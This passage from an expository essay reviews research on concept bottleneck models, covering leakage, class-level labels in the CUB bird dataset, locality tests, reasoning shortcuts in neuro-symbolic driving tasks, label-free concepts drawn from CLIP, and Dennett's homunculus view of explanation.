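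$$\hat{c} = \hat{p}\,\hat{c}^+ + (1-\hat{p})\,\hat{c}^-.$$

If $\hat{p}$ is 0.9 for "striped" and the vectors are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, the class predictor receives $(1.8, 0.1)$. If a person sees no stripes and sets $\hat{p}$ to 0, the class predictor receives $(0, 1)$ instead. Training prepares the model for such corrections by randomly replacing some of its predicted probabilities with the true labels.

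A CEM's explanation is its list of probabilities, but its vectors also vary from picture to picture. Another photograph with the same $\hat{p}$ might have $(1, 3)$ as its first vector, which would make the mixture $(0.9, 2.8)$. So two pictures can have identical concept scores but get different classes. In *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, Debot and Marra (2025) therefore treat CEMs as models with a side channel, a route for information other than the concept scores. They measure how much a model relies on the side channel by replacing its contents with something that doesn't depend on the picture and counting how often the answer stays the same.

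A model may need its side channel even when no concepts are missing. Suppose the right answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present. The two concepts determine the answer, but no weighted sum of them gives it. Debot and Marra point out that a model with a linear class predictor would therefore have to use its side channel.

*Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, by Saralajew and colleagues, measured how much a CEM's concept scores leave out. The CEM named 76.9% of the birds correctly. A linear classifier given only its concept probabilities named 69.7% correctly, and one given its vectors named 75.0%. The gap between the model and the probabilities was wider when the training labels described each photograph separately, with 67.5% for the model, 52.2% from the probabilities and 68.6% from the vectors. For an ordinary CBM, using only the probabilities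 lowered accuracy much less, from 72.6% to 69.0% in the first setting and from 58.2% to 57.2% in the second.

### Leakage

Concept scores can also carry information about the class beyond what the named concept expresses, which researchers call leakage. Suppose a model sorts pictures into zebras, tigers, horses and lions, and its "striped" score is always 0.95 for zebras, 0.85 for tigers, 0.15 for horses and 0.05 for lions. With a threshold of 0.5, the score is right about stripes every time. But the animal can also be identified from the exact score, which would be impossible from a true label for "striped".

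Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, states the condition in terms of mutual information, which measures how much one quantity tells us about another. A concept leaks class information if

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y),$$

where $\hat{C}_i$ is the model's representation of the concept, $C_i$ is the true label and $Y$ is the class. In the example, the true label narrows four animals down to two, which is one bit, and the score narrows them down to one, which is two bits. A score can also leak information about other concepts.

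In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained knee models with only one concept each and compared them with a predictor given that concept's true value. The predictor's typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. The joint models' errors were between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. A single score can't beat the true value by this much unless it contains other information about the knee. The independent models, whose training did not reward including such information in the scores, did about as well as the predictor given the true values.

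Hard scores prevent the kind of leakage in the zebra example, because rounding turns both 0.95 and 0.85 into 1. *CBM-Bench* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2026) compared six kinds of CBM on three image datasets, using a leakage measure from *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). Hard scores leaked almost nothing and soft scores leaked more. But hard scores can greatly reduce class accuracy. One of the datasets has only 40 concepts, all parts of objects, for 158 classes. On this dataset, class accuracy was 71–75% for models with soft scores and 9–10% for models with hard scores, although nearly all the models were 98% accurate on the concepts. A predictor that received the true concepts reached only about 12%, so most of the soft models' success came from information that isn't in the concept labels.

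### One set of labels for a whole species

The labels can also lead a model to ignore the concepts. In the original CUB data, each photograph had attribute labels from one online worker. These labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote within each class. If most photographs of crows had the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow got it. Nearly everyone who trains CBMs on CUB has since used these class-level labels.

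As a result, all photographs of a species have the same 112 labels, even when the bird is sitting on its legs or has its tail behind a branch. No two species have the same set. A model can therefore identify the species by any means, look up that species' labels, and score 100% on the concepts without detecting beaks. It will score higher than a model that checks each photograph for a curved beak, because that model loses accuracy whenever the beak is out of sight. Hard scores don't prevent this, since a list of 112 zeros and ones can still identify the species.

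Saralajew and colleagues found that the workers' labels and the class-level labels agree on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. When they counted only the labels that workers were sure of, agreement rose to just 84%. In about two thirds of the disagreements, the worker saw an attribute that the vote had removed, as can happen when males and females look different. Yet the audited CBM and CEM both agreed with the class-level labels about 95% of the time. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that a model can get so far above 82% only by using cues to the species.

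That is a little too strong, because workers make mistakes and a very good detector could agree with the vote more often than they did. But the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure. We'd expect a model that recognises species and looks up their attributes to score 95% on these labels, so that score can't be evidence that a model looks for the attributes.

Saralajew and colleagues next tested how well the concepts could identify a species if a model relied on what was visible. They gave three kinds of classifier the workers' labels for each photograph, but not the photograph itself. The best classifier named the right species 37.5% of the time. Guessing would give 0.5%, so the concepts are quite informative about the species, but published CBMs usually reach 70% or more. A model relying on what was visible could do better than 37.5%, since the labels contain errors and a yes or no leaves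 out degrees of redness or curvature, though the gap of more than thirty points still needs an explanation.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) describes the same concepts as complete because they predict the species perfectly. This holds for the class-level labels, which uniquely identify each species, but not for the labels of individual photographs. A person looking at a photograph can check only what is visible in it.

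### Looking in the right place

If a model scores "curved beak" by recognising the species, its score should depend on parts of the picture other than the beak. Margeloiu and colleagues looked for this with heat maps. In both joint and independent models, the map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg colour" missed the leg. They gave only a few examples and suspected that existing heat-map methods might be unsuited to CBMs. Alshami and colleagues later found that results vary widely between methods. With one method, 26–40% of a bird concept's heat fell on the right part, depending on the model, compared with 53–68% with another.

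*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, by Raman and colleagues, tests models by changing the pictures instead of using heat maps. A model respects locality if it predicts each concept only from the features relevant to that concept, such as the pixels of the tail for "red tail". In the first experiment, Raman and colleagues made simple pictures of triangles and squares in which the shape at one position gave no information about the shapes elsewhere. They then searched for changes to the rest of the picture that would alter the model's prediction for one shape. They could change the prediction in at least 40% of cases, and more often in networks with more layers.

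This is surprising, because using other parts of the picture would not have improved the networks' predictions on the training data. But the search could make any change outside the relevant region, and neural networks are known to be easy to fool with pictures designed for the purpose. So the experiment shows that the rest of a picture *can* change a concept score, but not that it does so in ordinary pictures.

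Raman and colleagues' test on CUB is closer to ordinary use. They covered a body part with a circular mask and compared the effect on concepts belonging to that part with the effect on other concepts. They found almost no difference, although hiding the beak should affect the score for "curved beak" far more than hiding the tail does. On photographs of everyday objects, where the concepts are objects such as forks, the difference was only 5%.

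Correlated concepts help explain how a model can be accurate without looking in the right place. Raman and colleagues prove that if a model already knows some concepts, it can predict another from them with an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1-\beta)^s.$$

Here $s$ is the number of available cues, each cue is present in at least a fraction $\beta$ of the pictures, and each is wrong at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the time when present. With five cues, each present in half the pictures and wrong 5% of the time, the bound is $0.05 + 0.5^5$, or about 8%. The second term holds for cues that occur independently. If all five always occur together, they are no better than one. In another experiment with artificial shapes, a model's prediction of one concept stopped depending on unrelated concepts only after training had covered about 75% of the possible concept combinations, but real birds show few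 of the possible combinations.

To test locality, Saralajew and colleagues used BagNets, networks in which each feature depends on a small square of the picture, and computed each concept score from a single square. They trained these networks only on the concept labels, to keep class information from entering the scores in other ways. Then they measured how well a linear classifier could predict the species from the scores.

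| Network | What each feature can depend on | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy from concept scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

With 33-pixel squares, the scores contain about as much information about the species as the workers' labels do. Most of the extra accuracy of the ResNet50 scores therefore seems to come from using more than a small area of the image. Some of that use is legitimate, since a 9-pixel square is too small to show the shape of a wing, and the networks may also differ in other ways. A small $\lambda$ allows joint training to improve species accuracy while concept accuracy falls. When Saralajew and colleagues trained the BagNet-33 jointly on concepts and species, species accuracy rose from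 43% to 55% and concept accuracy fell from 90.4% to 70.6%.

A concept score can come from a small square in the wrong part of the image. For each concept, Saralajew and colleagues checked whether the highest-scoring square was near the right body part. With class-level labels, it was for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts and 1% of tail concepts. The network scored wings, bellies and tails largely from the head, which is the best guide to the species. The labels made the difference, because the same architecture with labels for individual photographs got 59% for heads and 46% for bodies, though still only 8% for tails.

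They also blurred body parts to see whether the scores would fall. In the local model, whose scores run from −1 to 1, blurring the part that a concept belongs to lowered its score by 0.437 on average, much more than blurring a random area did. But the drops showed the same bias. Blurring the head lowered the scores of head concepts by 0.755, while blurring other parts lowered the scores of their own concepts by only 0.135. In the CEM, whose scores run from 0 to 1, blurring the right part lowered the score by just 0.034, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the right part changed the CEM's answer about the species in 19.4% of cases, and comparing the concept scores before and after would have given a reader almost no clue why.

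There is some evidence, however, that concept labels can steer a model away from some false cues. Koh and colleagues trained models on images in which each bird species appeared on its own kind of background, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with 48–50% for the CBMs. Several species share each concept, so any one background was less useful for predicting a concept. But the test changed only the backgrounds, so it doesn't show whether a detector for one part of a bird relies on other parts, such as the head.

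The best test would separate the species from the attribute. *SUB* (2025) comes close, using artificial pictures of birds in which one attribute has been swapped for another. People recognised the new attribute 94.0% of the time, while the best CBM recognised it 45.7% of the time, worse than tossing a coin. Detectors that answered "absent" too readily would also score low, but they should rarely report the attribute that was removed, and six models that Alshami and colleagues tested on the same pictures still reported it 39–50% of the time. The synthetic pictures may confuse the models in other ways. Still, a model that looked up attributes by species would make the same mistake of reporting an attribute that the species normally has but the pictured bird lacks.

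### When leakage is useful

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model that has to recognise reptiles without the concept "scales" must get the missing information elsewhere or be inaccurate, and few people will use an inaccurate model. He therefore defends what he calls benign leakage, which meets two conditions. The part of the representation left over after the concepts must contain whatever else the picture reveals about the class, and the information about each concept must stay in the component that changes when a person corrects that concept.

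To encourage this, he adds a term to the training loss that penalises wrong class predictions when all the concepts have their true values. He tested this on a version of CUB with 22 concepts instead of 112. A leaky model with 500 extra neurons that could encode any information identified species with 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independent CBM without leakage. Both models predicted the concepts almost equally well, and correcting the concepts still improved the leaky model's predictions. Of the five neurons with the largest weights for each species, an average of 4.31 were the same concepts in both models. Two copies of the non-leaky model trained from different random starts shared 4.45. Without the extra loss term, the leaky model shared only 2.01 with the non-leaky one.

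This is a good reply to the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless. Espinosa Zarlenga agrees that it sometimes does, and several of the leaky models he tested barely responded to corrections until he added the new term. A further difficulty, according to Marcou and colleagues, is that correcting a concept usually leaves related information in the extra neurons unchanged. Their model updates the concept and this information together.

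But none of Espinosa Zarlenga's measures tests what in the picture raises a concept score. One of his experiments even suggests that a network can respond well to corrections without closely matching the concepts. He took an ordinary network with no concept labels in its loss, picked 22 neurons, and trained it to give the right species when those neurons were set to the true concept values. Corrections then worked well, although the neurons' own activations matched the concepts only moderately.

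He also argues that a partial explanation is still useful, but it matters where the leaked information is. If it is in separate neurons, we can truthfully say that the concepts and something else contributed to the answer, though that explanation is incomplete. If it is in the "curved beak" score, the score no longer means just "curved beak", and an explanation that uses the name misdescribes what contributed. Saralajew and colleagues also think some leakage is harmless. They ask only that researchers find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts.

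### False and circular explanations

The regress argument began from the premise that a concept-based explanation cites the model's detection of a concept. Suppose a CBM identifies a brown thrasher, a songbird with a slightly curved beak, and the explanation is that the model detected a curved beak. If the "curved beak" score responds to the streaks on the bird's breast and the colour of its eye, because these are good signs of a thrasher, then the explanation is false, just as "it detected stripes" was false of the detector that responded to dry grass.

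The model answered "brown thrasher" because its "curved beak" score was high, but that score responds to the signs of a brown thrasher. Citing the score to explain how the model identified the bird is therefore circular, since it amounts to saying that the model answered "brown thrasher" because the bird showed the signs of one.

Both faults are different from incompleteness. If a score tracks curved beaks but nobody knows how, the explanation is missing a step, which someone can add without changing the rest. Adding a step to the thrasher explanation would show that we have to withdraw it, because the model doesn't detect curved beaks. For the same reason, the critic's demand for an account of how the model detects them has no answer, and the regress can't start.

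This fault has practical consequences, which a missing step might not. A person who sees that the beak is straight might set the score to 0. If the class predictor has learned to use this score as evidence for particular species, its output will change as though the bird had also lost its streaks and eye colour. Saralajew and colleagues expect corrections to go wrong in this way, but they did not test this directly.

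How far this criticism applies depends on the model and its training. Most of the evidence comes from CUB, where models trained on class-level labels can do well by recognising the species, while the knee X-rays have separate labels for each image. A score can also respond to several parts of an image. In the local model, blurring a wing or a belly lowered the matching scores somewhat, though far less than blurring the head did. When Saralajew and colleagues switched to labels for individual photographs, the scores for body concepts responded more to the body, but no one has explained how the detectors work.

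## Whether labels, rules or another model can fix a concept's meaning

Suppose a driving system has an output that its designers call "pedestrian". Training has to tie that output to pedestrians rather than to crossings, traffic lights or busy pavements. The name alone doesn't do this, and the bird models showed that accurate predictions don't guarantee it either. Designers can use their knowledge of the task, another model's outputs, or human labels.

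### Twenty-seven ways to stop correctly

Knowledge of the task is the easiest of these to supply. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network turns the input into concepts, and a logical rule written by people turns the concepts into an answer. Training usually checks only the answers, in the hope that the rule will force the network to learn the intended concepts. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a driving task to show how this can fail. In the simplest version of the task, the network takes a dashcam photograph and predicts whether it contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. The rule is that the car must stop if either is present and may go otherwise.

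Suppose the network reports a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian, and never reports a pedestrian. The car still stops exactly when it should, so training doesn't correct the error. But when a person steps into an empty street, the explanation will be that the car stopped for a red light. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut, meaning that a model gives correct answers that obey the rule but assigns the wrong concepts to its inputs.

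We can count the shortcuts. Let $g$ be the true state of the two concepts, $\alpha(g)$ the state that the network reports, and $\beta$ the rule. A mapping $\alpha$ gives perfect answers if

$$\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta(g)$$

for every combination $g$ in the training data. The table shows three mappings that pass, with each pair giving the red light first and the pedestrian second.

| True state | Correct action | Intended report | Swapped report | "Red light" for everything |
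|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | go | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| (1, 0) | stop | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| (0, 1) | stop | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (1, 1) | stop | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |

Only the report (0, 0) lets the car go, so the network must report (0, 0) when the road is empty. Each of the other three states requires a stop, and any of the other three reports produces one. That gives $3 \times 3 \times 3 = 27$ perfect mappings, of which only one is intended. More photographs won't rule out the other 26, because all 27 give the right action for every possible photograph. If an obstacle were a third reason to stop, seven combinations would require a stop and there would be $7^7 = 823{,}543$ perfect mappings.

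This count lets each report depend on the whole scene. Suppose instead that the "red light" report can depend only on whether there is a red light, and the "pedestrian" report only on whether there is a pedestrian. On an empty road, both reports must be 0. When there is only a red light, the "pedestrian" report is still 0 because there is still no pedestrian. The "red light" report must therefore be 1 for the car to stop. By the same reasoning, the "pedestrian" report must be 1 when there is a pedestrian, so only the intended mapping remains.

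This restriction is easy to impose when the inputs are already separate, as when a model adds two handwritten digits and can process one image at a time. In a street scene, someone first has to separate the pedestrians from the traffic lights. Marconato and colleagues mention hand-drawn boxes and existing object detectors for this, but these then supply much of the meaning that the rule was supposed to supply. Even with the restriction, some rules don't fix what the concepts mean. If the answer is "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, a model that reverses both concepts still always gives the right answer.

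A shortcut becomes dangerous when the network is reused under a different rule. An ambulance may pass a red light in an emergency, so if it uses the network that reports pedestrians as red lights, it will drive on when there are people in the road.

### When the model also learns the rule

Most concept bottleneck models (CBMs) also learn the step from concepts to class, which leaves more room for error. In the driving task, 216 combinations of a mapping and a rule give perfect answers. Eight of these are harmless, because they at most swap the two outputs and reverse what 0 and 1 stand for, and the learned rule compensates. In *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues call the other 208 joint reasoning shortcuts.

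They say that a model has the *intended semantics* if it matches the true concepts and the true rule except for harmless changes of this kind. They prove that training on answers alone will produce such a model under these conditions:

- The input always settles which concepts are present.
- The concepts always settle the correct answer.
- The model can't become more confident by hedging between concept combinations that lead to different answers.
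- No joint shortcut that always gives the same report for the same true state fits the training data.

When these conditions hold, any model that fits the data as well as possible has the intended semantics. The first condition fails whenever a parked van hides a pedestrian. The third excludes shortcuts that mix several reports, and Bortolotti and colleagues show that many common designs meet it. The last is the most demanding, and the driving task violates it in 208 ways.

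Even when all the conditions hold, the outputs have no names. A person still has to compare them with labelled pictures to find out which output tracks pedestrians and whether 1 means present or absent. So when a model learns its own rule, the task can at best separate the concepts without naming them.

Bortolotti and colleagues trained CBMs without concept labels on four tasks. They matched each model's outputs to the true concepts as favourably as possible, then scored its answers, concepts and learned rule, with 1 being a perfect score.

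| Task | Answers | Concepts | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add two handwritten digits | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Say whether the sum is odd | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Classify artificial scenes of simple objects | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Choose driving actions from real dashcam photographs | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Addition provably has no shortcuts when the model processes each digit separately, and in that setting the model learned the right concepts. To tell whether a sum is odd or even, a model needs to know only whether each digit is odd, so it can merge the ten digits into two groups. Supplying the correct rule raised the concept score on that task only to 0.43. The driving result is weaker evidence, because a model that often chooses the wrong action may not have learned the task.

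### What it costs to remove the shortcuts

A second task can tie the "pedestrian" output to pedestrians, which the first task didn't do. Suppose each dashcam photograph also comes with the correct decision for an ambulance in an emergency, which must stop only for pedestrians. If there is only a red light, the car stops and the ambulance goes, and only the correct report gives both answers. If there is a pedestrian, both must stop, so the network has to report a pedestrian, although it can still be wrong about the light. Four of the 27 mappings remain, and "pedestrian" is correct in all four, because the training answers now depend on pedestrians in a way that they don't depend on red lights.

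Somebody has to provide the extra answers, though, and it can be hard to see which task will help. Marconato and colleagues discuss a model that learns to add digits from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 2 + 3 = 5. The model could get both sums right by reading 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 2 as 4 and 3 as 1. They suggest also training it to multiply the digits, and say that this leaves only the intended reading. But a model that swaps 4 with 5 and 2 with 3 still gets both sums and both products right, because order doesn't matter in addition or multiplication. More varied examples work better here, since also training on 5 + 5 = 10 and 3 + 5 = 8 fixes the reading of all four digits.

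Designers can also add to the rule, for instance by stating that red and green lights are never on together. A network that detects green lights correctly then can't report a red light when a pedestrian crosses in front of a green one. It can still report a red light as a pedestrian. Designers can't add to every rule, though. For example, they can't change the rules of arithmetic to help a network read digits.

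Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct its input from the concepts, which discourages it from merging things that look different. If this prevented all merging in the driving task, six mappings would remain. The network could no longer label everything a red light, but it could still swap red lights and pedestrians. Reconstruction also requires an additional network, and Marconato and colleagues consider it impractical for complex real scenes.

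If shortcuts remain, designers can still find out which concepts they affect. A method called bears trains several networks, usually five to ten, and pushes them toward different solutions. One may label every pedestrian as a red light while another does the opposite, so averaging their predictions gives low confidence for both concepts. Their predictions for green lights match if the task allows only one solution for that concept. The method needs no concept labels, but it doesn't remove the shortcuts.

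Remedies that need no labels have worked poorly when the model also learns its rule. On the odd-sum task, Bortolotti and colleagues tried reconstruction, a penalty for using too few concepts, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to assign the same concepts to altered copies of a picture and different concepts to different pictures. None of these improved the concepts or the rule, even in combination, although contrastive learning reduced merging. Marconato and colleagues list four remedies tested on the real driving photographs, including direct concept labels, and none removed every shortcut.

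### Matching outputs to a person's concepts

So far, the right concept has been the one the designers wrote into the task. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023) instead define success relative to the person who reads the explanation. They imagine giving this person a set of knobs, each of which changes one property of the scene that the person has a word for. The person turns the "pedestrian" knob and watches the machine's outputs. If one output responds only to that knob, the person can safely give it the knob's name.

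In their notation, $G_1, G_2, \ldots$ are the properties and $M_j$ is one of the machine's outputs. The machine's concepts are *aligned* with the person's if every output has the form

$$M_j = \mu_j(G_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the single property that the output depends on, $N_j$ is random noise, and $\mu_j$ translates the property into a score. As long as that property stays fixed, forcing any other property to change must leave the output alone. The average output must also only rise, or only fall, as the property increases.

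The definition is causal because the person changes the scene instead of just observing it. Pedestrians and crossings usually appear together, so a crossing detector may look like a good pedestrian detector in ordinary traffic. Turning the "pedestrian" knob puts a pedestrian on a motorway, where there is no crossing to detect.

The requirement that the output only rise or only fall excludes a different failure. Suppose an output depends only on the distance to the nearest pedestrian, but is 0.9 at 5 metres, 0.2 at 10 and 0.7 at 15. A reader would need a table to convert it to a distance. Marconato, Passerini and Teso therefore argue that separating the concepts, which researchers call disentanglement, isn't enough to make them interpretable.

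This definition distinguishes two of the shortcuts in the driving task. The network that swaps red lights and pedestrians is aligned, but its outputs have the wrong names, and a person turning the knobs would swap those names. The network that outputs "red light" for everything isn't aligned, because two knobs move the same output. The only new name that would fit that output is "reason to stop".

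Checking for alignment in this sense doesn't require knowing how the network computes its scores, but it does require adjusting individual features of an image, which researchers can't do directly in a real photograph. They can approximate these adjustments with edited or artificial pictures, as *SUB* does for birds, but such pictures cover only the changes that someone thought to make.

### Concepts from another model

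For most tasks, nobody has labelled the pictures with concepts. Post-hoc CBMs avoid needing these labels by starting from a trained network. Designers freeze the network, add a layer that turns its activations into concept scores, and train a new class predictor on those scores. The added layer can learn from an auxiliary dataset, a separate collection of pictures that people have already labelled with concepts, much as a concept activation vector (CAV) is learned.

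A concept bottleneck model (CBM) can also learn its concepts from a vision-language model, which is trained on pictures and text together. The most common choice is CLIP, which turns a picture and a phrase into vectors that are similar if the two match. In a label-free CBM, the target for the "striped" score is the similarity between CLIP's vectors for the picture and for the word "striped". Another design uses Grounding DINO to search a picture for objects that fit a phrase, and counts the concept as present if it finds one with enough confidence. A language model often writes the list of concepts too, so people may not even choose the words.

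Many of these models classify pictures about as well as networks without concepts. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) show in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that this accuracy is not evidence that the concepts mean anything. They replaced the concept layer with random directions in activation space and trained only the class predictor. With enough random directions, accuracy approached that of the original network. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 classes, models with real concept names did only slightly better than models with the same number of random directions.

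A small example shows why. Suppose a layer has two activations, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the original "zebra" score is $a_1 - a_2 = 2$. Two arbitrary concepts might be

$$s_1 = 2a_1 - a_2 = 5, \qquad s_2 = a_1 + a_2 = 4.$$

Neither concept stands for anything, but their scores together determine both activations, so the class predictor can recover the "zebra" score exactly as $(2s_1 - s_2)/3 = 2$. In general, if the activations vary in only $m$ independent directions, $m$ random concepts almost always suffice, however many neurons the layer has. Schmalwasser and colleagues extend the argument to activations on a curved surface, where the number of random concepts needed grows mainly with the surface's dimension.

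They tested the concepts themselves on artificial pictures of shapes with known colours and textures. They measured how often each concept layer was right, and then how well two class predictors worked from its scores. One predictor learned from the scores, while the other applied the correct rule for turning true concepts into the 36 classes. The second therefore worked only if the scores matched the concepts they were named after.

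| Source of the concept labels | Concepts correct | Classes correct, trained predictor | Classes correct, true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| True labels, same kind of picture | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| True labels, very different pictures | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| True labels, 25% random noise | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| DINOv3, another pretrained model | 58% | 100% | 78% |
| Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

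None of the failures showed in the trained predictor's results. Grounding DINO rarely detected these concepts, which explains its odd-looking result. A detector that marks nearly every concept absent can be right about most concepts in most pictures and still be useless for telling the classes apart.

### Different pictures and systematic mistakes

The second row of the table shows what can go wrong with an auxiliary dataset even if every label in it is correct. The layer learned "striped" from abstract patterns and then had to find it on small shapes. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means that the concept keeps its definition but the pictures change. Schmalwasser and colleagues adapt a known bound on the resulting error:

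$$\text{error}_{\text{task}} \le \text{error}_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2} d + \Omega + \lambda.$$

Here, $d$ measures how easily a classifier can distinguish the two sets of pictures by their activations, $\Omega$ allows for the limited number of examples, and $\lambda$ is the combined error of the best single detector for both sets. The estimate of $d$ is $2(1 - 2\epsilon)$, where $\epsilon$ is the error rate of a classifier trained to identify which set a picture came from. If the classifier can only guess, $\epsilon$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0. If it is wrong 10% of the time, $d$ is 1.6 and adds 0.8 to the bound, which then guarantees almost nothing because the worst possible error is 1. The estimate is more useful for comparing datasets. On the artificial pictures, its correlation with the actual loss of accuracy was above 0.9, and computing it requires no concept labels for the new task.

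A vision-language model can label the task's own pictures, which avoids the shift but introduces mistakes. The table shows that the kind of mistake matters more than the number. If the model often labels pictures that show only water as "boat", a detector trained on those labels will treat water as evidence of a boat. The detector can't learn a pattern like this from mistakes that are unrelated to anything in the picture.

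Schmalwasser and colleagues express this with the average

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde{c}(x) - c^*(x))\, f_j(x)\big],$$

where $\tilde{c}$ is the borrowed label, $c^*$ the true one and $f_j$ an activation. If this average is zero for every activation, training on the borrowed labels leads to the same detector as training on the true ones. Say $f_j$ is 1 for water and 0 otherwise. Two false boats on water among four pictures give an average of 0.5, but one false boat and one missed boat, both on water, give 0. Flipping a quarter of the labels at random doesn't strictly meet this condition, because it draws every score towards the middle. But the right label still outnumbers the wrong one by three to one for any kind of picture, so the detector usually ends up on the correct side.

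The paper also proposes ranking labelling models by how strongly their mistakes correlate with the activations. Grounding DINO ranked best because it had the lowest average correlation, 0.142, against 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. The differences are small, and Grounding DINO did far worse than the others under the true rule, so the ranking is a poor guide to which labels to use.

Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, compared human labels on three datasets with those of three models that learned from natural images. On artificial 3D scenes, which are an unusual test for such models, the best model was right about only 32% of the concepts it reported and found only 30% of those present. The best figures were 69% and 67% on photographs of celebrities, and 97% and 90% on the CUB birds. The bird result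 is hard to interpret because CUB's usual labels describe a species, not what is visible in each photograph.

The CBMs trained on these labels still often gave good answers. On the 3D scenes, a label-free CBM scored 0.96 for its answers and 0.31 for its concepts, while an ordinary CBM scored 0.99 for both. On the celebrity photos, where the task was to predict gender, the label-free model scored higher than the ordinary one for its answers (0.99 against 0.95) but lower for its concepts (0.41 against 0.75). Debole and colleagues chose models commonly used for this purpose. Newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes could still be systematic.

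Whether borrowing concepts from another model ends the regress depends on the critic's question. Pointing to CLIP doesn't explain how the network computes "striped". Some designs run CLIP on every new picture, so a full explanation would also have to cover how CLIP detects stripes, which is itself unexplained. A label-free CBM uses CLIP only during training, so CLIP helps explain how the detector was made but not how it works now.

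Borrowing the concept from CLIP gives an indirect reason to count the score as a score for stripes. CLIP learned from captions that people wrote, so how it applies "striped" depends on how they used the word, but it can also introduce mistakes of its own.

### Labels from people

Human labels connect a word to pictures directly. If people label the dashcam photographs for red lights and pedestrians, and the photographs include all four combinations of present and absent, only the intended mapping fits the labels. The annotators don't have to define the words, just as someone can teach "ochre" by example. A regress about what the output means can therefore stop with how the annotators use the words.

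But labels fix a concept's meaning only in the cases they cover. If no labelled photograph contains both a red light and a pedestrian, three of the 27 mappings still fit the labels. The full driving dataset has 21 yes-or-no concepts, which allow more than two million combinations, and Marconato and colleagues warn that a flexible enough network can match the labelled combinations and be wrong about the rest. Labelled scenes can also fail to show which feature the detector uses, as with the stripe detector that responds to dry grass. Even a score that matches every label can carry extra information.

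Correct concepts don't guarantee a correct rule, either. Bortolotti and colleagues trained a CBM to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, but left out every pair with an even digit followed by an odd one. A model can get all the training pairs right by coding even digits as 0 and odd digits as 1, then subtracting the second code from the first. But the missing pairs then give −1, which isn't a possible answer. The model scored 0.01 on those pairs without concept labels and 0.40 with a label for every digit. It reached 0.97 only when the researchers also trained the rule on the true concepts.

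Readers may also disagree with the annotators about what a word covers. Annotators have to decide whether "pedestrian" includes a person in a wheelchair or a cyclist pushing a bike, and a reader who would decide differently will misread the explanation. Marconato, Passerini and Teso point out that most concept labels come from existing collections, which may use familiar names in unfamiliar ways. They also note that doctors and patients need different concepts, since "intraepithelial" may be essential to a doctor but meaningless to a patient. More labels from the same annotators won't resolve such differences, but a definition or a few disputed examples might.

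## Explaining a concept detector through simpler parts

Labels can settle what a "pedestrian" score should mean, but they don't explain how a network computes it. According to premise 4 of the regress argument, we can explain the computation only by citing the detection of further concepts. But the computation is ultimately arithmetic on pixels, so we can try to break the detector into simpler and simpler parts.

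### Homunculi that get stupider

Daniel Dennett defended explanations of this kind in *Brainstorms* (1978). Critics accused psychologists of explaining vision by imagining a little man, or homunculus, who watches a screen inside the head. This explains nothing if the little man sees the way we do. Dennett replied that a theory may use homunculi freely, provided that each is stupider than the person they make up together. For example, we could divide a chess player into one homunculus who lists the legal moves, another who scores the resulting positions and a third who picks the highest score, none of whom can play chess. We then divide each one further until the remaining homunculi do something so simple, such as answering yes or no when asked, that a machine can replace them.

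An explanation passes Dennett's test if each step breaks a job into simpler ones. An account of a stripe detector fails if one of its parts has to recognise stripes, and passes if the parts only compare the brightness of neighbouring strips. The test concerns what each part does, not how accurately it does it, so it doesn't matter here that many concepts are harder for networks to learn than the classes they help to explain.

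We can still ask how the simplest part works. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden and Carl Craver argue that explanations stop at whatever a field treats as basic. Molecular biologists usually stop at molecules and ions, although physicists can explain both further. On this view, someone explaining a classifier can stop at weighted sums. A chip designer would go on to ask how a processor multiplies two numbers, but the answer would be the same for a stripe detector as for a payroll program.

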